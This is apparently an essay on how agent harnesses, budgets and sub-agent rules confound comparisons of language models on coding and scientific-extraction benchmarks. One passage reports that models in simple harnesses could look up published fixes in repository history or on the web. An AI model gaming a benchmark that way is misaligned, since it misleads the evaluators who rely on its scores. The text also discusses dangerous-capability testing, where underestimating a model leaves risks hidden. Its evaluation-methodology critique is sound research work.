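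Nearly equal gains are what we'd expect if model and harness did not interact, yet Zhang and colleagues treat the reversal as a visible interaction. If both models had the WarpGrep sub-agent, gains of 2.1 and 2.2 points could reverse their order only if their initial scores were within about a tenth of a point of each other, or roughly one of the 731 public tasks. Otherwise, the reversal must come from comparing one model with WarpGrep to the other without it, which would be an ordinary confounded comparison.

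### What counts as an equal budget

A fair comparison between single agents and multi-agent systems seems to require equal budgets, and the result depends on what the tester counts toward the budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) counts reasoning tokens but not prompts or final answers. When budgets measured this way were equal, single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems on questions that require combining several facts.

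The paper explains this with the data processing inequality from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *X* everything a sub-agent has read, and *R* the report it writes using only *X*. Then

$$I(Y;R) \le I(Y;X)$$

where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. The report can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

This doesn't prove that one agent is better, because a model may use a short report more effectively than a long, complete history. The faster progress after clearing the conversation suggests that this sometimes happens. For coding agents, leaving out prompts also excludes most of the tokens, since the harness resends the history at every step.

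Coding experiments often limit steps instead, and some caps, like the one in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, don't count sub-agents' calls.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the cap is 100 steps in the main conversation. Every session starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the session's history. A 100-step session then uses about 6 million input tokens, by the formula given earlier. Each step takes ten seconds, and the main agent waits while four sub-agents work in parallel.

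| Invented example | Main steps | Sub-agent steps | Total input tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, alone | 100 | 0 | 6 million | 1,000 seconds |
| Agent B, four sub-agents | 100 | 4 × 50 | 13 million | 1,500 seconds |
| Agent C, four sub-agents | 40 | 4 × 40 | 6 million | 800 seconds |

Agents A and B both reach the cap, but B takes three times as many steps and uses more than twice as many tokens. Agent C uses as many tokens as A but takes twice as many steps, because short histories take fewer tokens to resend. If B's sub-agents ran on a model with a tenth of the price, B would cost only about 12% more than A.

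Each way of setting a limit therefore favours a different kind of agent.

| Limit | Favours | Ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the main conversation | Agents that delegate | All work by sub-agents |
| Steps in every session | Models that combine many actions in one step | The length of each step |
| Tokens | Models that write little and harnesses that send little | Differences in price and speed |
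| Money | Cheap models, cheap sub-agents and cached text | Work that a low price makes affordable |
| Time | Parallel work and fast servers | The total number of tokens |

Time limits can favour a group of agents over a single agent even when the group's final advantage is small. After five minutes on NL2Repo, the group in Lyu and colleagues' study scored 47.2% and the single agent 16.9%, but the final gap was 3 points. Server speed can also affect how much an agent gets done within a time limit. When Liu and Han ran the Qwen models on their own server, each step took about twice as long in Claude Code, so they generally gave it at least twice as much time as the other harnesses.

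Cost is no more stable a measure, because providers change their prices. Lyu and colleagues priced all three generations of GPT at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so their cost figures measure token use, whereas a customer choosing between the models would want the actual prices.

An equal token limit, if tight enough, mainly rewards brevity. Liu and Han took finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on which their three harnesses had nearly equal pass rates, and counted every run with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Pass rates fell to 53.5% for Claude Code, which typically wrote the least, 49.2% for OpenCode, and 33.7% for mini-SWE-agent, which typically wrote the most. An agent that knew about the limit might have worked differently, so this doesn't show how the harnesses would perform under a real limit.

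A tester can avoid choosing a single budget by saving the work at regular intervals and reporting the score, elapsed time and cost at each save. Lyu and colleagues did this, so their study can show that the group had an early lead when compared by time but was at a disadvantage when compared by cost.

### Switching sub-agents off

Withholding sub-agents makes effort easier to measure. In *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026) tested a new command-line interface for Epydemix, a library for modelling epidemics. They compared it with the library's ordinary Python interface by running Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code on five tasks, with five sessions per task for each interface. They withheld sub-agents "so that the measured effort is that of a single agent", along with planning tools and web access.

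All the turns and tokens in a session therefore came from one agent, but the measures of effort still changed by different amounts. On a task about the timing of school closures, the new interface raised the median number of turns by 38%, the cost by 81% and the total time by 104%. Gozzi and colleagues report these measures separately. Their study compares two interfaces with the same model, so it didn't need to measure how well the model delegates.

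In a comparison of models, the same restriction could remove a real difference in ability. Lyu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on ten ProgramBench tasks, with and without permission to delegate. When allowed to delegate, the model started 4 to 13 sub-agents on four tasks and at most two on each of the others. Permission to delegate raised the score by 12.6 to 18.6 points on three of those four tasks, and on the fourth the model scored above 99% either way. On the other six tasks, the two scores were within 2 points.

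Each setup had only one run, but the pattern suggests that Opus 5.5 delegated mainly where it helped. Withholding sub-agents would remove those gains but would not affect a model that never delegates. To measure how well models judge when to delegate, a tester would have to run every model with and without permission to delegate, and count the tokens in all sessions.

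## Different harnesses with the same functions: the Material Database Agent study

Some researchers run models in different harnesses and argue that the comparison is still fair because the harnesses can do the same things. This approach, called functional matching, means they don't have to connect a model to another company's software. It has become easier to defend as harnesses have grown more alike. For example, Willison (2026) noted that coding agents widely supported sub-agents by March 2026.

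In *Material Database Agent*, Chandrasekhar, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026) used five models to build databases of material properties from scientific papers. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 ran in Codex CLI, while Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen-3.5 and GLM 5V Turbo ran in Claude Code. They write that both harnesses "support exactly the same workflow" and conclude that any differences in performance "should be directly attributable to model capability".

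### From scientific papers to a database

The main agent passes the user's PDFs to marker-pdf, an open-source program that converts each paper into a text file, with its tables intact, and separate images of its figures. Each paper gets its own folder. The main agent then starts sub-agents called doc-writers in parallel. Each doc-writer reads the text and images in one folder and saves the data to a file in a fixed format. Another sub-agent, the csv-writer, combines these files into one table.

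Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested the system against two hand-compiled databases. One has 366 rows on the mechanical properties of alloys. The other, MeltpoolNet, has 789 rows on metal 3D printing, in which a laser melts powder into a small pool of metal. For each database, they took 100 random rows that matched a row in the model's table and compared the values.

These are the average errors on the alloy database. Yield strength is the stress at which a metal starts to deform permanently, ultimate strength is the highest stress it can withstand, and Young's modulus measures stiffness.

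| Average error | GPT-5.2, Codex CLI | GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | Opus 4.6, Claude Code | GLM 5V Turbo, Claude Code | Qwen-3.5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield strength, MPa | 40.5 | 137.5 | 0.29 | 119.1 | 122.3 |
| Ultimate strength, MPa | 57.6 | 71.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Elongation, percentage points | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 46.0 |
| Young's modulus, GPa | 19.5 | 56.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 8.9 |

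Opus did much worse on MeltpoolNet. The F1 scores in the next table fall when a model extracts wrong values or misses known ones, and 100% means it did neither.

| MeltpoolNet | GPT-5.2, Codex CLI | GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | Opus 4.6, Claude Code | GLM 5V Turbo, Claude Code | Qwen-3.5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser beam diameter, F1 % | 76.5 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| Spacing of laser tracks, F1 % | 60.0 | 93.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 | 100 |
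| Depth of melted pool, F1 % | 36.1 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Depth-to-width ratio, F1 % | 18.6 | 75.0 | 21.8 | 66.7 | 62.1 |
| Melting temperature, average error in kelvins | 172.6 | 82.9 | 156.8 | 13.9 | 10.0 |

Chandrasekhar and colleagues attribute the alloy results to the models' ability to read graphs, because they say almost all the information in the alloy database is in figures. Opus's average error of 0.29 MPa makes this doubtful. If a graph's stress axis runs to 2,000 MPa and the image is 1,000 pixels high, one pixel covers 2 MPa. An average error well below that suggests Opus took most of its yield strengths from text or tables.

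The study's own test of graph reading doesn't favour Opus over GPT-5.4 either. On a single graph with five known temperatures, GPT-5.4's average error was 1.27 kelvins and Opus's was 1.61. One graph is little evidence, but it gives no reason to expect GPT-5.4's yield-strength error to be more than 400 times Opus's. Something else in the extraction process may have gone wrong, possibly in the harness.

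### What the two harnesses shared

All five models worked from the same papers with the same PDF parser, prompt templates and output format. Chandrasekhar and colleagues don't show that the following were equal:

- the system prompts that each harness adds to the task
- the resolution at which the harness shows an image to the model
- how much of a long file the harness returns before cutting it off
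- the models' reasoning effort
- access to the web, where an agent might find the published databases
- when sub-agents start, what instructions they receive and which model they use

Any of these could affect the results, even if both harnesses offer "file access". If a harness shrinks a figure, the axis labels may become unreadable. If it cuts off a long text file, a table near the end may never reach the model.

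Comparing Opus and GPT-5.4 through functional matching assumes that harness effects and interactions are negligible. But two pieces of software can perform the same function with very different success, as the two OpenClaw adapters did.

Average differences were small in the larger harness swaps, so it is still reasonable to guess that two mature harnesses will perform similarly. But those experiments tested coding, and none measured how well a harness presents scientific figures.

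### Differences in the manuals

The manuals of the time describe different rules for starting sub-agents. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code "proactively delegates tasks" based on the user's request and the sub-agents' descriptions. An Anthropic guide from March 2026 gave much the same rule.

Codex's rule for starting sub-agents changed between versions. OpenAI's *Multi-agents* describes an experimental feature that users had to switch on, after which Codex could start sub-agents without being asked. OpenAI's *Subagents*, as it appeared online in May 2026, describes a feature that is on by default but starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks. By June, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026), users could choose either rule or forbid sub-agents altogether. Chandrasekhar and colleagues give no version number for either harness,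 so we can't tell which rule applied to the GPT models.

This difference may have mattered less than the manuals suggest. The study prompted the main agent to start a separate doc-writer for every folder, which counts as an explicit request in Codex and should also trigger delegation in Claude Code. But the paper also describes starting sub-agents as the main agent's decision, and it doesn't report how many each model started. Codex allows six open sub-agent sessions at once by default, and the alloy papers filled 79 folders. A main agent could work in batches, give several folders to one sub-agent, or skip some folders.

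Token use varied widely between models in the same harness. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.2 used 194 million tokens and GPT-5.4 used 14 million. In Claude Code, Qwen-3.5 used 143 million and GLM 5V Turbo used 15 million. Some of the difference may come from how tokens were counted. GPT-5.4's tokens cost almost seven times as much on average as GPT-5.2's, perhaps because only one total includes cached text. If the totals are comparable, they suggest that models nominally following the same workflow did very different amounts of work.

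The sub-agents' instructions also differ. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a custom sub-agent in Claude Code gets the system prompt from its own file and basic details about its environment, but not Claude Code's main system prompt. OpenAI explains that Codex adds the custom file to the configuration of an ordinary session. Codex's usual instructions may therefore remain in place. Even if both sub-agents get the same text about extracting material data, their other instructions can differ.

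Chandrasekhar and colleagues published their sub-agent files only in Claude Code's format. Codex uses another file type with different fields, and the paper doesn't explain how they adapted the instructions. Both published files turn on a memory setting, which in Claude Code lets a sub-agent keep notes between sessions. Notes from one model's run could have influenced the next run unless someone cleared them.

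It isn't certain which model did each extraction. Both files set the sub-agent's model to "opus", a name that normally selects an Anthropic model. Anthropic documents a setting that changes which model the name selects, and the researchers may have used it to run the sub-agents on GLM and Qwen. The three models' very different results suggest that they did, but the paper doesn't mention it. The sub-agent's model is similarly uncertain in Codex. In a companion page also titled *Subagents*, OpenAI writes that Codex may choose a sub-agent's model if the user hasn't set one, and may prefer a faster model for quick scans. Logs showing which model handled each request would resolve both questions.

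### Comparisons inside Claude Code

Opus, GLM and Qwen all ran in Claude Code. If its version and settings stayed the same, the harness effect cancels when we compare these three models. Their yield-strength errors range from 0.29 to 122 MPa, almost as widely as the errors of all five models, which range from 0.29 to 138 MPa. Models in the same harness can therefore differ by as much as Opus and GPT-5.4 do. This makes it plausible that the models caused that gap too, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from Codex CLI.

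The other alloy measurements give more reason to suspect a harness effect. On both ultimate strength and Young's modulus, all three models in Claude Code had smaller errors than both models in Codex CLI. On ultimate strength, the errors were below 4 MPa in Claude Code and above 57 MPa in Codex CLI. The three models in Claude Code come from three different companies, and both models in Codex CLI come from OpenAI. Either a weakness of the GPT models or a problem with figures or tables in Codex CLI would produce this pattern. The study can't distinguish these explanations because every GPT model ran in Codex CLI and no other model did.

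Comparisons inside Claude Code still include interaction between model and harness. Claude Code is a native harness for Opus but not for GLM or Qwen, so its prompts and tools may suit Opus better. On MeltpoolNet, however, Opus scored below both GLM and Qwen on every measure in the table. Any native advantage was not enough to put Opus ahead on every extraction task.

Chance is another possible explanation, and Chandrasekhar and colleagues report no reruns. A few large mistakes can greatly raise an average error. GLM's average error was 119 MPa on yield strength but only 1.9 MPa on ultimate strength, which suggests that it got most rows right and a few badly wrong. If all 100 rows had a yield strength, ten errors of about 1,190 MPa would be enough to produce the 119 MPa average. Those ten rows could come from one paper with an unusual table, which GLM might read correctly on another run.

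Repeated runs on scientific data can differ a great deal. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) includes ten bioinformatics tasks that require agents to carry out complete analyses, such as finding the genetic cause of a disease in a family. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI four times on nine of the tasks. The four sets of results contained identical items on two tasks and had no items in common on another.

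Chandrasekhar and colleagues graded an alloy row only if the model had found the right composition, paper and hardness, and they counted an error only if the model had filled in the value. A model that skipped difficult papers or left difficult cells blank could therefore have a smaller average error than one that attempted everything. Different models were probably also graded on different rows, which makes the comparison less precise than a paired one.

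### Runs that would settle the attribution

The researchers have published the raw output files, so they could fix the grading without rerunning any model. They could score all five models on the same rows and report blank cells as well as errors. If GPT-5.4 still had a much larger yield-strength error than Opus, the next step would be to run each model in the other's harness.

That would mean running GPT-5.4 in Claude Code and Opus 4.6 in Codex CLI. The Opus run should be feasible, since Fa and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Codex CLI. The possible results have different explanations:

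| Result of the exchange | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 still makes large errors and Opus still makes small ones | The models differ |
| GPT-5.4 improves greatly and Opus gets much worse | Codex CLI, as set up in this study, causes the errors |
| Both models do worse than in their native harnesses | The models and harnesses interact |

Each of the four pairs would need several runs, so that one misread paper doesn't decide the result. The researchers would also need to keep the harness versions constant, use a script to start one doc-writer per folder, and record which model each doc-writer used. Cost is not a serious obstacle. The five models' runs cost $359 in total, and at the same prices and token use, running GPT-5.4 and Opus once each in the other harness would cost about $130.

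A smaller test could check the explanation based on graphs. The researchers could give GPT-5.4 the same figures in three ways: directly, through Codex CLI, and through Claude Code. If it read them well directly but badly in Codex CLI, they would know the problem was in the harness and could look at how Codex CLI handles images.

### Attributing the score to the pair

Other researchers also tested models in different harnesses but drew more limited conclusions. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose 10,000 training examples for a model that answers questions about images. Each agent had ten rounds to submit a selection, see how well the trained model scored, and try again. Every agent had the same workspace, command-line program, submission checks, training procedure and tests.

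Kang and colleagues state that the agents differed in model, harness and hosting, and label each result with both the model and the harness. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 averaged 33.7 points, Codex with GPT-5.4 averaged 33.3, and OpenHands averaged 33.2 with Qwen3.5 and 32.8 with Kimi K2.5. The agents faced the same problem because they shared a workspace and rules, but their harnesses still differed, so the 0.4-point gap between the first two agents doesn't measure the difference between Opus and GPT.

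Changing only the instructions made a larger difference than changing the agent. With Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, the average was 32.9 when the agent had to justify each attempt with evidence and 34.0 when it had to adapt a published method. That is a difference of 1.1 points, compared with a range of 0.9 points across the four agents. These small differences are rough estimates because each condition had only three sessions, and the reported range for Claude Code, 32.5 to 34.0, is impossible for three sessions that average 33.7.

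Fa and colleagues do not compare models separately from their harnesses, because the harness heavily influences an agent's performance. They tell readers to interpret each result as the combined performance of a model and its harness. They ran many of the models in more than one harness. The table shows the average share of required steps that the agents completed, as judged by GPT-5.1.

| Steps completed, % | Codex CLI | Claude Code | OpenCode |
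|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.5 | – | 87.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.6 | – | 68.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 82.5 | – | 75.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 65.7 | – | 80.5 |
| Devstral | 47.9 | – | 65.0 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 12.5 | – | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.0 | – | 62.9 |

Codex CLI and OpenCode both let a model run commands and work with files, so matching harnesses by function would treat them as equal. But MiniMax M2.1 completed 61 percentage points more of the work in OpenCode than in Codex CLI, and Qwen3-Coder completed 63 points more. Qwen3-Coder's zero in Codex CLI probably reflects a failed connection between the model and the harness, because a model that can do most of the work in one harness should manage at least a few steps in another. With one run on ten tasks, differences of a few points could be chance, including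 Opus scoring 4 points higher in Codex CLI than in its native harness.

Fa and colleagues don't follow their own advice consistently. They rank the models in one figure and conclude that the best proprietary models complete much more of the work than open-weight models. Their ranking seems to use each model's best harness. Within OpenCode, the proprietary Gemini 3 Pro completed less of the work than the open-weight models Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax M2.1.

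## One shared harness for every model

Fa and colleagues' ranking changes if it includes only the results from OpenCode. Ranking models in a single harness is the most common remedy for the confound. The tester fixes the harness's version, tools, prompts and limits, then runs every model in it. Any effect the harness has on all models equally cancels out, but the interaction between model and harness remains, so the result is a ranking of the models in that harness.

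### What the leaderboards hold fixed

On SWE-bench's bash-only leaderboard, every model works through the command line in mini-SWE-agent. This leaderboard is now the default view of SWE-bench Verified results. According to SWE-bench, the maintainers use one configuration for all models and list the harness's release number with each score. They limit changes to general fixes and clearer prompt wording, and don't tune the setup to raise scores.

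A harness this simple is also easy to check. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* explains that the log of a mini-SWE-agent run is identical to the messages the model received. A reader can therefore use the logs to see whether one model got information that another didn't.

DataCurve uses the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, for every score on the leaderboard of DeepSWE, the benchmark on which four companies compared their September models. The competitors' scores that Meta and Google copied from the leaderboard therefore share a harness. Epoch AI reports that each setup attempts all 113 tasks four times. Running out of time or context counts as a failure, but errors by the model's provider or the test machines don't count. Each model has a separate entry for each reasoning setting, because a shared harness doesn't control how much the model reasons.

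The tasks have to match too. Epoch AI's version of SWE-bench Verified leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489.

An earlier version of the SWE-bench Pro leaderboard, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, ran every model in SWE-agent. On the current version, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the five highest scores come from mini-SWE-agent and the rest appear to come from SWE-agent. When Scale AI added mini-SWE-agent, it reported comparable results from the two harnesses for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but results for one model can't show that the harnesses are interchangeable for the others.

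The limits changed as well. Most models on the current leaderboard could take 250 turns with no limit on cost, but some older results come from runs with a cost cap and a 50-turn limit. GPT-5's score rose from 23.3% in Scale's first results to 36.3% and then 41.8%, all apparently in SWE-agent. Looser limits probably explain much of the rise, but the reasoning settings may also have differed, since the later two scores are for the high setting and the first is listed without one. The newer GPT-5.2, also listed without a setting, scored 29.9%, which is not enough to conclude that it is worse at programming than GPT-5.

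The Terminal-Bench team built a harness for comparing models. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) explains why products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI are poorly suited to this. Some stop to ask the user for approval, and some accept only their developer's models or work best with them. They also run inside the task's container, where broken software or a bad network connection can disable them. Terminus runs outside the container and has a single tool, a terminal window to which the model sends keystrokes. The launch announcement for *Terminal-Bench* says the team kept Terminus simple to avoid favouring any model.

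In 2025 Terminal-Bench suggested Terminus for testing a model rather than an agent, and Vals AI later ran every model in Terminus 2, the successor to Terminus. Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard has since moved mostly to native harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude models ran in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex, Grok models in Grok Build and Meta's Muse Spark in Muse Code. But the Gemini models ran in mini-SWE-agent, and GLM and Qwen ran in Claude Code.

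That leaderboard therefore contains several small shared-harness comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% and GLM-5.3 scored 41.8%, both in Claude Code at the maximum effort setting, so the harness effect cancels from that 23-point gap. The near-tie between GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (57.9%) is weak evidence of how the models compare, because GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code.

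Scores on the same version of even a well-known benchmark can be hard to reconcile when nobody names the harness. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* reports 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Snorkel AI reports 60.9% for the same model and version.

### Two simple harnesses that disagree

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs SWE-bench Pro in the Terminus 2 harness for its public dashboard. Two of the models in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also ran in a different harness, mini-SWE-agent, on Scale's leaderboard.

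| SWE-bench Pro, % | Terminus 2 (CAIS) | mini-SWE-agent (Scale Labs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | 50.5 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | 51.9 |

The models in each column ran in the same harness, which gave them little more than a command line, but their order reverses between columns. Opus 4.6 leads by 6.2 points in Terminus 2 and trails by 7.2 in mini-SWE-agent. With 731 tasks, chance is unlikely to explain a 13-point swing.

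The surrounding environments differed, however. CAIS stopped each attempt after 100 minutes. It also hid each project's history and blocked GitHub, because it had found that models in simple harnesses could look up published fixes in the history or on the web. If Scale's containers allowed these lookups and GPT-5.4 used them more than Opus did, access to the answers would partly explain the reversal.

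Results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 suggest that Terminus 2 is part of the reason. The figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the two Gemini Pro models come from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, and the others from a comparison by Snorkel AI.

| Terminal-Bench 2.1, % | Native harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.1 | 36.9 | +29.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3 | 54.8 | +22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.1 | 68.5 | +10.6 |
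| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 78.2 | +5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5 | 51.5 | +7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.1 | 63.8 | +6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 74.6 | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.9 | 54.2 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7 | 70.3 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 | 74.4 | −8.1 |

GPT-5.4 trails Opus 4.6 by 9 points in Terminus 2 but leads it by 7 when each runs in its native harness. The advantage of a native harness varies so much between models that no single correction would reconcile the two columns. The gaps between harnesses are also much larger here than in most of the harness swaps described earlier, though those swaps mostly used other models and benchmarks.

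The size of the loss also depends on the tasks. CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in both Codex and Terminus 2 on SWE-bench Pro and found a difference of 4.2 points, compared with 22.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Claude Code trailed Terminus 2 with Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but led it with Fable 5 on version 2.1. Snorkel AI reports that the order also reversed with Opus 4.6 alone, whose score rose from 58.0% to 70.1% in Claude Code between the two versions but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in Terminus 2. The repaired tasks or updates to Claude Code, rather than the change of model, could therefore explain the reversal.

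### Ramp's test of native and bash-only harnesses

Ramp, which sells software for managing business spending, ran models in their native harnesses and again with only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) lists the three largest and three smallest losses, along with each model's score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Native, % | Bash-only, % | Change |
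|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |

Terra leads Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points in the native column and trails it by 10.6 in the bash-only one. Grok 4.7 and Muse Wonder also swap order. Fable 5.2 comes first in both columns.

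All twelve scores are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each came from 500 attempts. If each model attempted 500 tasks once and the two harnesses gave different results on a fifth of them, the change in a score would have a standard error of about 2 points. Chance could therefore explain Opus 5.5's gain, but Terra's loss is far too large.

The reversal is weaker evidence about the harness than it looks, because only the bash-only column compares the models in the same software. In the native column, Terra presumably ran in Codex and Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, so Terra's 2.6-point lead there may be due to Codex being the better harness for these tasks. The reversal could also have happened because the bash-only harness suits Terra badly, and two columns aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

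### Whether stronger models lose less

micjm noticed that the best models lost little in the generic harness and plotted the change in score against the index for 13 models. The fitted line explains 30% of the variation, with a p-value of 0.051. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.55, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.85.

The 13 models also aren't independent, since several share a developer and a native harness. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra lost the same amount, although Terra's index score is twice as high. Muse Wonder scored almost the same as Terra on the index but lost 9 points less. The developer may therefore affect the loss more than the model's general ability does.

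The index itself may contribute to the trend. Artificial Analysis runs some of its agent tests in a general harness called Stirrup. If such tests count towards the index, a model that performs well in unfamiliar harnesses will score higher on the index and also lose less in Ramp's test.

Comparisons within one company's models support the claim better. In CAIS's test on SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 scored 4 points lower with Terminus 2 than with Codex, GPT-5.4 mini 12 points lower and GPT-5.4 nano 15. The older GPT-5 scored 25 points lower. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the drop was much smaller for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. The limited room for a gap near 100% explains only part of that difference, because the odds of success with Codex were 2.8 times those with Terminus 2 for GPT-5.4 and 1.4 times for GPT-5.5.

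Some strong models score higher in the simple harness. On Vals AI's SWE-bench page, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. But the Claude Code and Codex runs cost half as much or less and finished about four times as fast. The models probably reasoned less in those runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

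The trend is plausible on average but isn't reliable enough to use for correcting an individual score. GPT-5.4 was a leading model when OpenAI released it, and it still lost 22 points in Terminus 2.

### Training in one harness and running in another

A developer can train a model on records of successful runs, which show it which tools to call, how to write each request and when to stop. Because those records come from a particular harness, the model may learn that harness's conventions along with general programming skill. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), in *DCAS*, found that models fine-tuned on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points when run in another. Before fine-tuning, the models varied far less.

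If commercial models have the same weakness, a shared harness puts models trained on different tools at a disadvantage. However, 29 points is the largest loss, and other models may lose less.

Training can also carry over to a different harness. DeepSWE-preview's developers started from Qwen3-32B and trained it in R2E-Gym. In the repeated runs described earlier, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points in R2E-Gym and by 15.0 in nano-agent. R2E-Gym's tighter limit on tool calls may have lowered its score there, but the training clearly taught it more than habits specific to one harness.

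### Running a rival's model in a vendor's harness

A tester could choose a popular product such as Claude Code as the shared harness. Terminal-Bench reported in May 2025 that Claude Code accepted only Anthropic's models, so at the time it couldn't be used for most comparisons. Testers now run other models in it through a compatibility layer, which translates between the harness's format and the one the model's server expects.

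The layer has to translate the conversation and tool descriptions for the model, then turn the model's reply into a request the harness can carry out. A mistake in either direction can make a valid action look invalid. If the layer drops the model's earlier reasoning, the model may have to repeat the work. These faults lower one model's score in a comparison where the harness is supposedly the same for all.

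In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Claude Opus 5.5 used Anthropic's own interface in all three harnesses, while other companies' models needed a compatibility layer in Claude Code. On the larger task set, the three models that needed the layer scored an average of 0.5 points lower in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, while Opus 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher. Any harm from the layer was therefore small in that study. A failed connection can reduce a score to zero, as with Qwen3-Coder in Codex CLI in the bioinformatics tests.

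Harnesses built for comparison also need translation. Terminus reaches different providers through LiteLLM, a library that offers one interface to many models. To rule out a connection fault, a tester can check the logs for rejected tool requests and run the affected model through its developer's own interface to see whether the score changes.

### Fair ranking against realistic use

A common complaint about bash-only leaderboards is that they lower the scores of models trained for richer tools. On its SWE-bench page, Vals AI concedes that someone might build a better harness for a particular model, but says it aims for a framework that is fair to all of them. It adds that a single tool puts the burden of the task on the model. Command-line skill is also useful in its own right, and a model that works only with familiar tools is less adaptable.

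That reply justifies the ranking as a measure of how well models program through a command line, but not as a measure of general programming ability. A model that can't find the bug can get the same low score as one that finds it but handles the shell badly.

Zhang and colleagues raise the related concern that a standard harness rules out gains a better harness could have produced. For example, Opus 5.5's skill at knowing when to delegate to sub-agents doesn't raise its score on a bash-only test.

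Critics also object that the scores come from running models in mini-SWE-agent or Terminus 2, which hardly any customers use. This is a good objection for someone choosing between Claude Code and Codex, who should compare those two products with the models they will use.

The products change constantly, which is a drawback for tracking models' progress. A tester can keep a small harness unchanged for years, or rerun the older models when it has to change. A simple harness may also predict results in other harnesses fairly well. Estimates of model ability from Terminus 2 alone closely matched estimates from many harnesses. But a prediction that is good on average can be badly wrong for one model, as it was for GPT-5.4.

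A shared harness could become less neutral as it becomes more popular. mini-SWE-agent's code is public and several leaderboards use it, so a developer could train a model specifically to work in it. The model's score would then rise on all of those leaderboards, even if the model improved little in the products people use.

### Finding the most a model can do

Some testers need to estimate the most a model can do rather than rank it against others. For example, a dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

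If a low score helps to justify releasing a model, underestimating the model is the more dangerous mistake. People who misuse it won't restrict themselves to the tester's harness. They can try several, write new tools and keep whatever works. In the notation used earlier, the tester wants the highest expected score of model *i* over all harnesses *j*:

$$\max_j\,(\mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}) \;\ge\; \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_A + \gamma_{iA}$$

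The right-hand side is the expected score in a shared harness A. Apart from noise, it cannot exceed the upper limit. GPT-5.4 mini scored 37% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus 2 and 66% in Codex, so testing it only in Terminus 2 would have understated its upper limit.

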